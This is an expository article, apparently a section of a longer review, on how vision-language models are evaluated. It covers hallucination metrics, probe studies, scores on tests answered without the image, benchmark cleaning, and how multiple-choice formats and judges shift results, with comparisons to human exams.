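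A model can therefore appear more accurate by describing less of the image. In *Generate, but Verify*, Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-1.5 to rewrite its own phrases when it rated them as likely hallucinations. With a stricter threshold, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 30.4% to 10.2%, but the share of objects covered also fell, from 52.2% to 26.9%. For this reason, *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) reports an F1 score for mentioned objects alongside CHAIR.

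### What models encode but do not answer

Researchers can also compare a model's answers with its internal activations, usually by training a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property from the activations. The classifiers that detected covered objects better than the models' answers did were probes.

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared models with their own vision encoders, the components that turn an image into numbers for the language model. In the matching tasks, the model sees a dot on one image and has to choose the corresponding dot out of four on another. To get an answer from the encoder alone, the team compared its features at the five points and picked the most similar pair, with no training. Only the depth task needed a trained readout. These are the results for an encoder called DINOv2:

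| Task | Read from the encoder | Model's answer | Model's answer to a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Same point under other light or angle | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Which image matches the art style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Which image shows a different object | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |
| Same part of a similar object | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
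| Part with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |

On several tasks, the model did no better with the image than without it. Most of the visual information still reached the later layers of the language model, where the researchers could read it. Tuning the prompt helped little, and retraining the language model helped more than retraining the encoder. The comparison favors the encoder, though, because the researchers tell the readout which points to compare, while the model has to find the marked dots and work out what it is being asked.

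The gap can be very large when the answer needs a specialised word. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, trained probes to name dog breeds and bird species from LLaVA-1.5's visual features. The probes were right 92% of the time, while the model's written answers were right 27% of the time. For counting up to four objects, the figures were 93% and 81%. Even the probes did poorly on relative position, so the model seems to lack that information. The breed result is weaker evidence against the model than it looks, because the probes had learned from labelled examples of exactly these breeds, whereas only 0.17% of the LLaVA fine-tuning data concerned dog breeds.

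Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how many wrong answers have this cause. They asked two models about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs, such as the colour of a traffic light. For each wrong answer, they used a probe to check whether the model's representation of the image contained both the object and the correct attribute. Both were present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's.

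A probe can report evidence that isn't there, so the team also calculated a lower bound:

share of errors with evidence ≥ 1 − (share where the probe finds nothing) / (share where it finds nothing after noise covers the object)

The bound assumes that the probe finds nothing at least as often on errors without evidence as on the noisy images. For LLaVA-1.6, the probe found nothing in 15.6% of errors, and the published bound implies that this rose to about 69% with noise. The lower bound is therefore 1 − 0.156/0.693, or 77.5%, for LLaVA-1.6. It is 61.0% for Qwen2.5-VL.

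The researchers then increased the models' attention to the part of the image with the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports their diagnosis, although about three quarters of the supposedly fixable errors remained. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2026) reports that highlighting the relevant regions also improved accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models.

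In other cases, a familiar answer replaces the right one. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models on images altered to show an unexpected number of things. In 62.5% of the cases where a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters gave the expected but wrong number, a probe had assigned the true number a probability above 50% in at least one middle layer. For a smaller model, the figure was 49.8%.

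A gap between a model's activations and its answers doesn't always show hidden understanding. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of the image that each question was about. On 83 questions where one model had hardly reacted to the blurring, probes on six models' encoders told blurred from clear images 72–79% of the time, but the models' top answers changed only 2–11% of the time. Detecting blur is much easier than identifying what was blurred, and a model may still recognise a blurred chair and so give the same answer. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) warns more generally that probes can exaggerate how much a model draws on an image unless researchers repeat the test with the visual evidence removed.

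Probes can also miss attributes that a model identifies in its answers. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) lists five attributes on which a model answered at least 93% of questions correctly, while none of the probes got above 67%. Three of the five attributes concerned small parts of a person, such as the hair, which the probes may have lost by averaging over a larger area. In the same paper, the model misread the question "What state is this in?", which was meant to ask about conditions such as "open" or "wet", and answered with US states such as California. Its accuracy was 0.1%, but this does not measure whether it could see that something was wet.

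These results show that a wrong short answer is poor evidence that a model has not registered something in an image. They don't show that a critique would reveal what the model registered, because the same language model writes both the answer and the critique. Some evidence suggests that writing helps. *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026) found that models fail to use some of the text they recognise in images, and that reasoning in words fixes this. But interpreting a painting is very different from reading a sign, and none of these studies compares what probes find with what a model writes in a critique.

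## How much can a model score without the image?

A correct short answer can also be weak evidence, because a model may reach it without using the image. The usual check is the blind score, which is the model's score when evaluators withhold the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University ran this check on GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, which were among the strongest models when the study began.

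The six tests were VQA-RAD (yes/no questions about radiology images), MicroVQA (microscopy), MedXpertQA-MM (expert-level medicine), MMMU-Pro (30 academic subjects) and two video tests. The models got the same prompts with and without the images, and were not told when an image was missing. Even without the image, the VQA-RAD prompt included an instruction to base the answer on "the visual evidence in the image".

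Asadi and colleagues divide a model's accuracy without the image by its normal accuracy. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy across the six tests. Averages for individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%, and the team places the medical tests at the upper end.

The paper also states that, for every model and test, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. Unless the paper's counts come from separate runs, they contradict this in two cases. Gemini-3-Pro answered 32% of the MicroVQA questions correctly without images and 69% with them, a gain of 37 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, its accuracy rose from 38% to 78%, a gain of 40 points.

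Newer models still answer many questions correctly without the image. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), 28 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 4 Argon, averaged 35.5% on 1,116 questions when given the images and 21.0% without them.

### Correcting the ratio for chance

The 70–80% figure includes points a model would get by guessing. Suppose a model scores 80% on a four-option test with the images and 56% without them. It keeps 70% of its score (56/80) when the images are removed. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model scores 55 points above chance with the images and 31 without them. It keeps 56% of its gain above chance (31/55).

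The distortion is larger for yes/no questions. If a model scores 75% with the images, random guessing would still score about 50%, or two thirds as much. VQA-RAD's ratio is especially hard to interpret because this experiment uses only yes/no questions from that dataset.

Asadi and colleagues published enough counts to correct nine of their results for chance. In the table, the assumed chance level is 25% for MMMU-Pro, which has four options per question, and 20% for the other two tests, which have five.

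| Test and model | Blind | With images | Ratio | Share of gain above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
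| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

The average score falls from 63% to 47% when the images are removed. A score of 47% is still high for tests that are supposed to measure visual understanding, particularly as MMMU-Pro's developers had already removed questions that text-only models could answer. But Gemini-3-Pro had the lowest score without the images and the highest with them on all three tests, so its lead can't come from answering more questions without the images.

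A model's score without the image shows only that it *can* answer questions from the text. The same model may well use the image when it has one, and Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images.

### A text-only model on a chest X-ray test

In another experiment, the Stanford team trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot process images. They used 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a four-option test about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, the model beat all the frontier vision-language models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

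The radiologists are a weaker benchmark than they sound. *Mirage* describes no human study, so the comparison is presumably with the three radiology residents, doctors still in training, whom Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested in *ReXVQA*. The residents scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3% on 200 cases. *ReXVQA* doesn't mention giving them any practice questions, whereas the text-only model was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source.

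The result is much more damaging to the test. GPT-4o wrote ReXVQA's questions and answer options from written radiology reports, without the X-rays. If it tends to phrase correct options in a certain way or repeat the same kinds of wrong options, a model can learn those patterns from the training questions. Asadi and colleagues suspect such patterns but do not identify them. Radiologists reviewed samples of the questions for clinical quality, but a pattern spread over thousands of questions would be very hard to notice in a sample.

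### Where blind answers come from

Part of a blind score comes from the question's wording, as with the multiple-choice question that names the plum blossom. This can happen in any format, including a critique prompt that gives the painting's title.

Models can answer some questions from prior knowledge, without seeing the image. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, give the example "How tall is the refrigerator?", which a model can answer roughly from the usual size of refrigerators. They found that GPT-4o, without images, answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro.

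To separate prior knowledge from patterns in a test, Brown and colleagues trained a text-only model on four fifths of the test's questions and scored it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had scored every question. On MMMU, the training made almost no difference (34.2% before, 33.6% after), so GPT-4o's success without the image probably comes from prior knowledge. On CV-Bench, which uses question templates, the score rose from 47.3% to 60.3%. Of its questions about which of two objects is closer, 64 included books, and books were the right answer in 60, so a model that has learned this pattern can answer most of these questions without the image.

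Skewed answers like these can also help a model that writes a short answer. Weak wrong options help only in multiple choice. If the alternatives to "resilience" were "speed", "thirst" and "electricity", almost any model would choose correctly. Multiple choice also lets a model score points by guessing at random.

The last source of correct answers without the image is leaked test items. Public tests end up in the web text that developers use for training, and a leaked reference critique could help a model just as a leaked answer key could. Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Pro scored higher on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM without images when the prompt named the test. This is consistent with the model remembering the questions, although it might only have inferred from the name what kind of answer to give. The prompts in the main experiment also named the tests, so the headline scores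 without images include any gain from naming them.

A 2017 study, cited in the essay *AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed* (2026), gives a rough idea of how much the question format contributes to a model's score. Without images, the model got 67% on yes/no questions and 27% on open-ended ones. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't have the answer, it had the answer to 34% of the yes/no questions and gained the other 33 points by guessing. Guessing would then account for most of the 40-point gap between the formats. This is only an estimate, because the two groups contain different questions.

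### Finding and removing the questions

Test developers often look for questions that can be answered from the text alone by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with removing the image without telling the model. GPT-5.1's accuracy was lower on all three tests they used when it was told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did better with silent removal in 23 of the 30 subjects and better with the instruction to guess in five.

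They infer that a model answering as if it had an image uses hidden cues that it doesn't use when told to guess. That is possible, but they did not examine its internals, and the instruction to guess may only make the model more cautious. Either way, developers who filter questions with a guessing prompt will miss some that can be answered without the image.

In B-Clean, the team's own remedy, evaluators silently remove the images, run every model they want to compare, and delete each question that at least one model answers correctly. They then test all the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. For GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, this deleted about three quarters of each test. MMMU-Pro shrank from 1,730 questions to 428, MedXpertQA-MM from 2,000 to 514 and MicroVQA from 1,042 to 240.

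Many of the deleted questions may have been good. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, of the questions, even if every question required the image. B-Clean does not distinguish questions answered by luck from questions that can be answered without the image. Adding a fourth model would delete still more questions.

The scores on the remaining questions are also hard to interpret. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. B-Clean keeps only questions that the model got wrong from the text alone, so a model that can't make out an image and repeats its text-based answer will usually be wrong again. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating these scores as absolute measures.

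They do recommend B-Clean for comparing models, and report that the rankings changed on two of the three tests, with GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapping second and third place both times. On the cleaned MMMU-Pro, the two models were 1.1 points apart, or about five questions. Cleaning lowered eight of the nine scores but hardly changed the order, and Gemini-3-Pro stayed first on all three tests.

Brown and colleagues used hand-written rules about predictable answers to remove 54% of the questions from VSI-Bench, a video test. For a model trained on similar questions, the gap between its scores with and without the video widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. When they deleted the same share at random, the gap stayed at 12.4, so the improvement depended on which questions they removed.

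### Descriptions of images that were never there

Asking open-ended questions does not solve the problem. Asadi and colleagues also wrote 200 open-ended questions about images, covering 20 subjects, and sent them to models with no image attached. More than 60% of the time, each frontier model they tested answered without acknowledging the missing image or expressing doubt. The team calls this a mirage. When they added a commonly used instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90–100% of the time.

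Models can give very specific answers about images they were never shown. When asked what tissue was on a slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each citing supposedly visible features. Gemini-3-Pro, asked which art movement a painting belonged to, named a fresco by Giotto and discussed the shading on the robes.

A scorer looking at the plum painting would immediately reject a critique about Giotto's robes, but a model that chooses "resilience" without seeing the painting gets full marks. Free writing therefore makes some made-up details easier to catch, as long as someone compares the text with the image. Vaguer remarks about balance or mood would fit many pictures, so critique tests, including those that use photographs, also need scores from models that haven't seen the image.

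A model can also answer from expectation even when it has the image. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) asked models whether an essential part of an object was present, using original pictures and copies with the part removed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly for 98.3% of the originals but only 44.1% of the edited copies. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 75.4%.

### Detecting answers that don't rest on the image

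Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of this in a model's internal activations. They ran each question with and without its image. They labelled the answer given with the image "mirage-like" if the run without it gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model in that run said it couldn't answer. They also reworded each question four times, which let them pair a mirage-like answer with a non-mirage-like answer to nearly the same question about the same image.

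Simple probes using the main activations of two open models told the paired answers apart 57–75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A classifier using only the text of the answers was right 45–67% of the time. The probes always did better, but on one test they scored just 68.0% to the classifier's 66.7%.

Accuracy rose to 71–97% when the probes used the difference between the activations with and without the image. The researchers had made the labels by comparing the same two runs, which makes this accuracy less impressive. The labels are also uncertain, because a model may read an X-ray correctly and still give the answer it would have guessed without it.

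Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text and ignores the image. In the other, it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. As evidence, they report that the question text alone raised one model's probability for the correct answer about 3.3-fold on MMMU-Pro but lowered it by about a third on VQA-RAD, where mirages were still common. If they are right, removing giveaway text from a test would help only with the first kind. They present the distinction as a hypothesis, and they did not alter the model's activations to see whether its answers changed.

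A simpler approach is to check whether the image fits the question before releasing an answer. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP, a separate image-and-text model, to measure how closely parts of the image match the question at each stage of processing. The match tends to grow stronger in the later stages when the image is relevant. Three quarters of the cases had a blank or unrelated image, and the check let through about 10% of these, or 7.5% of all cases. When the image is relevant, the check doesn't show whether the answering model used it.

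### Training models to decline

Standard training gives a model little reason to decline. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the best possible model with the best possible model that ignores images. The difference in their training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the correct answers, is

loss without images − loss with images = *I*(answer; image | question)

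The right-hand side is the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If the question already makes "resilience" almost certain, this information is close to zero, and training barely penalises a model for ignoring the painting. Ordinary training data also contain no questions with missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns how to handle them.

Ahmed and colleagues first trained models to match questions with the right images. They then showed each training question with its correct image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image, and trained the model to decline in the last three cases. Across 15 training runs on ten base models, the share of blank or wrong images that the model answered as if they were valid fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. These are the averages for four runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

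| Error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from a blank image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Answers from an unrelated image | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Answers from a wrong image of the same kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Declines although the image is correct | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The last row shows the drawback: the model also declines to answer about some correct images, and how often it does so varies a lot. In one run on another model, InternVL3-8B, that share rose to 44.3%, and accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. The judge model that counted the errors also tended to flag mirages where human annotators did not, so the rates of answering from bad images are probably too high both before and after training.

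Training on the wrong images seems to be essential. After training only on correct images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered questions about 96.4% of the blank or wrong ones, up from 44.7% with no extra training. Teaching it to refuse unanswerable questions about correct images left the rate at 77.3%. Training on all four kinds of image lowered the rate to 6.1%.

This kind of training would complicate the blind test. A model that declines to answer whenever the image is missing would score near zero on it, even if the questions were still as easy to answer from their text. Evaluators would then need a separate text-only model, like the one Brown and colleagues trained, to find out how well the questions can be answered from text alone.

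## What changes when the answer options are removed?

A model that has to answer without options can no longer guess among them. It also can't recognise an answer that it would not have come up with itself. Guessing is the easier of these to estimate. Rearranging the formula used earlier for SEED-Bench-2 gives *k*, the share of questions to which a model has the answer if it guesses evenly among *m* options on the rest:

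*k* = (observed score − 1/*m*) / (1 − 1/*m*).

A score of 60% on four-option questions implies that the model knew the answer to 47% of them, if it guessed among all four options on the rest. If it can always rule out two options, the same score implies that it knew only 20%. On the question about what the plum blossom stands for, a model that knows only that plum trees flower in the cold might reject "wealth" and "a happy marriage", then pick at random between "resilience" and "long life". The formula counts this as not knowing the answer, although the model knows something relevant.

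Ruling out options may not even require knowledge of the subject. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) answered six video tests using five mechanical rules, such as choosing the longest option or the one that shares the most words with the question. The best rule for each test scored between 2.9 and 9.7 points above chance. They picked that rule after seeing the results, so these figures are an upper limit for such rules. A language model can find subtler patterns, and Gemini 3.6 Flash without the video beat the best rule on all six tests.

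### The same questions in both formats

In *SPATIALAB*, Wasi, Faisal and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,400 spatial questions about everyday images, such as which object is nearer or whether a stack would stay up. They asked each question once with four options and once without any, and a judge model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, marked the open-ended answers. Without the options, scores fell by an average of 23.0 points across 25 models and by 22.6 points for people.

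The table also shows the share of answers that the guessing formula implies for the multiple-choice version. The average covers the 27 models with scores in both formats.

| Respondent | Multiple choice | Corrected for guessing | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.6% | 83.4% | 64.9% |
| Average of 27 models | 45.0% | 26.6% | 22.6% |
| InternVL3.5-72B | 54.9% | 39.9% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.3% | 39.1% | 40.9% |
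| o4-mini | 53.2% | 37.6% | 37.9% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 30.5% | 7.3% | 18.6% |

The correction shrinks the models' average gap to 4 points but leaves people with a gap of more than 18. Even if people could always rule out two options, the formula would give them 75%, still 10 points above their open-ended score. Something besides the loss of guessing must have lowered that score. Some questions may be unclear without the options, and the judge model may have rejected reasonable answers.

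Wasi and colleagues conclude that multiple choice alone can overestimate practical spatial reasoning. That may be true, but the gap by itself is weak evidence for it, because people show a gap too. By the same reasoning, multiple choice would overestimate people's spatial reasoning by about 23 points, and it is hard to believe that people misunderstand a third of these images.

Open-ended scores separate the models more clearly. InternVL3.5-72B and GPT-5-mini are less than a point apart on multiple choice but almost 18 points apart without options. After correction for guessing, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini score no lower when they have to write the answer. Most models keep roughly the same rank (the rank correlation between the two formats is about 0.8), but InternVL3.5-72B drops from first to thirteenth. Llama-3.2-11B scores higher without options than the guessing correction predicts, probably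 because it loses points when choosing an option, which the correction doesn't account for.

Wasi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 40% of the questions and tested it on the rest. Its multiple-choice score rose from 25.6% to 36.6%, while its open-ended score rose only from 34.4% to 35.5%. This suggests that the model got better at choosing options rather than at spatial reasoning. But in the main results, the same model scored 41.4% on multiple-choice questions and 12.9% on open-ended ones. These scores are so far from the starting scores in the fine-tuning experiment that the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

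### Outfits in a sitcom

*Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?* (Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and colleagues, July 2026) reports drops that look even worse for the models. It tests them on the order in which a named character changes outfits during an episode of *The Big Bang Theory*. In the multiple-choice version, the model picks one of five options. In the open-ended version, it describes the outfits in order, and Claude scores the answer 0, 0.5 or 1.

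When the answer options were removed, accuracy fell from 38.0% to 13.0% for InternVL2-8B, from 37.2% to 19.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 23.3% to 2.9% for LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, and from 61.2% to 49.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Al-Ratrout and colleagues attribute part of the models' multiple-choice accuracy to the limited set of options.

Guessing may explain nearly all of the difference. One of the five options is always "I don't know", so a model that ignores it and guesses among the other four has a 25% chance of being right. With *m* = 4, the formula gives 17% for InternVL2, 16% for Qwen2.5-VL and 48% for Gemini, all within about 4 points of their open-ended scores. LLaVA-NeXT-Video did no better than guessing among the four.

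The comparison is rough, because the open-ended scores cover only 47–52 questions per model, while the multiple-choice scores cover all 129. The size of the gap also depends on whether partly correct descriptions of an outfit sequence earn half points. If only fully correct descriptions count, the three open models together got none of 151 right, and Gemini got 14 of 52 (27%).

An experiment that kept the options gave better evidence of missing understanding than removing them did. The team replaced the character's name in each question with another main character's and left the video unchanged. The three open models changed their answer in only 14–31% of cases. They did so more often when the new character was of a different gender (20–43%) than when the gender was the same (7–17%). The correct sequence for the new character may not have been among the options, but a model that was following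 the named person should still have changed its answer much more often.

### How scoring changes the size of the gap

Piercy and colleagues asked Gemini 3.6 Flash the questions from six video tests with and without options. They scored the open-ended answers in two ways. In the first, two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, each compared the answer with the correct option's text and rated it from 0 to 100, with 80 or more counting as correct. In the second, a language model that had not seen the video picked the option closest to the written answer, and the answer counted as correct if that option was the right one. The "corrected" column again uses the guessing formula with each test's average chance level.

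| Test | Multiple choice | Corrected for guessing | Written, matched to an option | Written, Claude as judge | Written, GPT as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 86.7% | 83% | 77.1% | 63.2% | 54.0% |
| EgoSchema | 80.6% | 76% | 73.9% | 22.6% | 30.2% |
| LVBench | 84.1% | 79% | 67.7% | 63.8% | 56.0% |
| QBench-Video | 74.7% | 60% | 66.2% | 64.2% | 60.3% |
| Perception Test | 82.6% | 75% | 69.8% | 65.6% | 64.5% |
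| Video-MME v2 | 68.2% | 64% | 49.3% | 43.6% | 38.0% |

Multiple choice gives the highest score on every test, but the size of the gap varies widely. On QBench-Video, which includes yes/no questions, guessing could account for the whole gap. On EgoSchema, the gap is 58 points when Claude judges the written answers and 7 points when each answer is matched to the closest option. Most of the written answers were closer to the right option than to the wrong ones, but not close enough for Claude to call them mostly correct. Matching is more lenient because a vague answer can still be closest to the right option.

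Across the tests and systems in the study, changing the judge moved the average rating of the same answers by up to 14.7 points and the share marked correct by up to 11.9 points. The pass mark had an even larger effect. The average gap between the formats ranged from 13.0 to 42.2 points, depending on the rating an answer needed to pass. Scoring the same answers again with the same judge changed almost nothing, so the shifts between judges came from real differences in how they score. A published gap between multiple-choice and open-ended scores is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the judge and the pass mark.

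### Showing the options at the end

Some AI systems search a video in several steps, choosing which parts to inspect before they answer. If such a system has the options from the start, it might look for evidence for or against each one. Piercy and colleagues designed an experiment to test whether this explains the advantage of multiple choice.

In a method called Option-Delayed Replay, an agent first searches a video and answers without seeing any options. Its state is saved at every step, including its messages and tool outputs. The agent then restarts from the last step, sees the options and must choose one without searching further. In another version, it restarts from the halfway point, sees the options there and continues.

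Two of the three agents, Deep Video Discovery (DVD) and Active Video Perception (AVP), have public code. The third, Gaia, is proprietary. Piercy and colleagues, who work at the company OnDeck AI, call it "our primary loop" and withhold its design, so it appears to be their own product. These are the results on LVBench, a test with long videos:

| How the agent answers | Gaia | DVD | AVP |
|---|---|---|---|
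| In writing, judged by Claude | 58.7% | 50.8% | 47.2% |
| In writing, matched to an option | 67.8% | 58.3% | 56.5% |
| Options shown at the last step | 79.2% | 70.3% | 77.6% |
| Options shown halfway | 81.1% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Options shown from the start | 82.3% | 73.7% | 76.3% |

Showing the options throughout the search, rather than just at the last step, added only about 3 points for Gaia and DVD and slightly lowered AVP's score. Across all six tests and all three agents, scores with the late options were at most 3.4 points below the ordinary multiple-choice scores. For Gaia, the late options closed 79–100% of the gap between written answers and multiple choice. The finding doesn't depend on the proprietary agent, because the published scores imply that late options closed at least about 70% of the gap for the two public ones.

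Most of the gap therefore arises when the agent turns what it has found into an answer, not during the search. Matching and last-step replay use the same option-free search, but replay scored 11 to 21 points higher on LVBench. In replay, the agent can compare the options with everything it has observed, while the matching model has only a short written answer. The matching model also picked no option for 10–20% of the LVBench answers, and these counted as wrong.

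It is less clear what the agent does with the options at that last step. It may recognise something it observed but didn't mention, learn what kind of answer is expected, or discard unlikely options and guess. The method prevents the options from guiding the search but cannot prevent guessing. Gaia scored 38.3% on LVBench without any video, compared with 25% by chance. Piercy and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can also reason about its evidence again once it has the options.

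Seeing the options early somewhat influenced how the agents searched. When the options appeared halfway, the agents' use of a tool for searching clips rose from 4.0% to 10.1% of next actions, and their use of a tool for inspecting frames fell from 76.2% to 70.2%. The agents did not stop earlier or look at different parts of the video.

Mistakes in the answer key do not explain the gap either. For the same study, annotators rechecked LVBench and changed the key for 313 of the 1,530 usable questions, sometimes only rewording the answer. With the new key, Gaia scored 86.3% on multiple choice and 70.5% when its written answers were matched to options.

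### Option order and formatting

Options can also lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to the image, because some models favour certain answer letters. In the outfit questions, InternVL2-8B chose E 42% of the time, although E was correct only 24% of the time. A test can therefore overestimate or underestimate such a model, depending on how often the correct answer falls on the letter it favours.

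A common way to control for option order is to ask each question several times, moving every option through the different positions. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) did this in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, and also varied how the options looked. They combined four kinds of label (such as "A" or "1"), four ways of setting off the label (such as "A." or "(A)") and three ways of separating the options, which made 48 formats with the same meaning. They tested seven models on five sets of image questions.

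Changing the format changed the models' rankings on all but the most stable of these sets. On A-OKVQA, a test of general knowledge about images, LLaVA-OneVision ranked second-lowest in one format and first in another, and its accuracy differed by nearly 50 points. Replacing a bracket with a full stop does not change a model's understanding of an image that much, so the difference cannot be explained by understanding alone.

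Much of the effect comes from how the text is split into tokens, the same step that distorted some POPE scores. Some models split "(A)" into the tokens "(A" and ")", so the token "A", which they are supposed to answer with, never appears in the question. With formats that were split this way, accuracy fell by an average of 43.4 points for LLaVA-1.5, 30.6 for LLaVA-OneVision and 18.3 for Qwen2-VL, but rose slightly for Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-VL. MMMU and MMMU-Pro, two of the most widely used tests, write their options as "(A)".

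Stronger models seem less sensitive to format. On one test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy varied by 9 points across the 48 formats, while the 32B version's varied by less than 3 and GPT-5.2-mini's by about 4. However, the larger of two Gemma-3 models varied more than the smaller one. In the video study, shuffling the options changed Gemini 3.6 Flash's score by at most 1.3 points on any test, and replacing letters with digits changed it by at most 0.6.

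Scores can also depend on how an answer is formatted. The released scorer for QBench-Video accepts only a bare letter. When Gemini 3.6 Flash answered without the video, it wrote most of its letters in brackets, and the scorer gave it 17.3%. A more tolerant scorer gave the same answers 50.8%.

Rosenthal and colleagues also removed the options from three of the tests and compared the model rankings with and without them. They report Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.67 on V\*Bench, 0.52 on HRBench-4K and 0.09 on A-OKVQA. Roughly five out of six pairs kept their order on V\*Bench, and little more than half did on A-OKVQA.

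The team takes this as a sign that multiple-choice results reflect how models select options as well as how they reason. The A-OKVQA figure is the most striking but probably the least informative. Formatting changes alone, such as different punctuation, changed the order of the models on that test, and a ranking that unstable cannot agree closely with any other. Seven models are also very few for such a comparison, and the team did not systematically check its judge model on all the tests.

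### Evidence from human examinations

Researchers have compared the two formats in examinations of people for decades. Mee, Pandian and colleagues (2023) ran one of the best-controlled comparisons, *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions*, as part of a real examination for US medical students. They took professionally written multiple-choice questions and made a second version of each by removing the options. They assigned the versions at random, and no student got both versions of the same question. On the 71 questions they scored, students averaged 80% with options and 65% without.

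The team had started with 100 questions, but three physicians read a sample of the written answers and rejected 29 questions as too ambiguous to score without options. If a question asks for the best next step in diagnosis and lists five laboratory tests, a student knows that the answer is a laboratory test. Without the list, the student could defend many other steps. Piercy and colleagues made their open-ended video questions by withholding the options, so this kind of ambiguity may account for part of the gap they found.

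Random guessing explains little of the students' 15-point difference. Students guessing at random would pick the least popular option as often as any other, but on average only 1% of students chose it. The students presumably used partial knowledge to discard options, like the model that uses the flowering season of plum trees to reject "wealth". However, 13 of the 71 questions were easier without options. Mee and colleagues found no clear sign that these questions had a tempting wrong option, which might have explained the result.

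The written questions predicted multiple-choice performance as well as the multiple-choice questions did, so their lower scores do not mean that they tested a different ability. Mee and colleagues correlated success on each question with the student's result on the rest of the examination, which was itself multiple choice. The average correlation was 0.18 with options and 0.19 without. However, students took 27% longer to answer the written questions.

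Older work with schoolchildren supports the same conclusion, with one exception. Traub and Fisher (1977), in *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests*, gave 199 eighth-grade pupils the same questions in one written-answer and two multiple-choice formats. Verbal comprehension was the only area where they rejected the hypothesis that the formats measured the same attribute. In that area, the written-answer test differed from both multiple-choice tests. This exception matters for critiques because they depend on language more than most tests do.

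*Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education* (Sher, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) is less conclusive than its summary suggests. The review pooled scores from 1,191 students in six groups. Written scores averaged 0.52 standard deviations lower than multiple-choice scores, but the uncertainty range ran from 1.34 lower to 0.30 higher. When the reviewers left out one study in which students did much better in writing, the difference grew to 0.86 standard deviations and was clearly distinguishable from zero. That study's investigators had marked the answers by hand, which is a reason to be wary of it. But all the score data came from three studies, and leaving out the one with the opposite result will always make the others look consistent.

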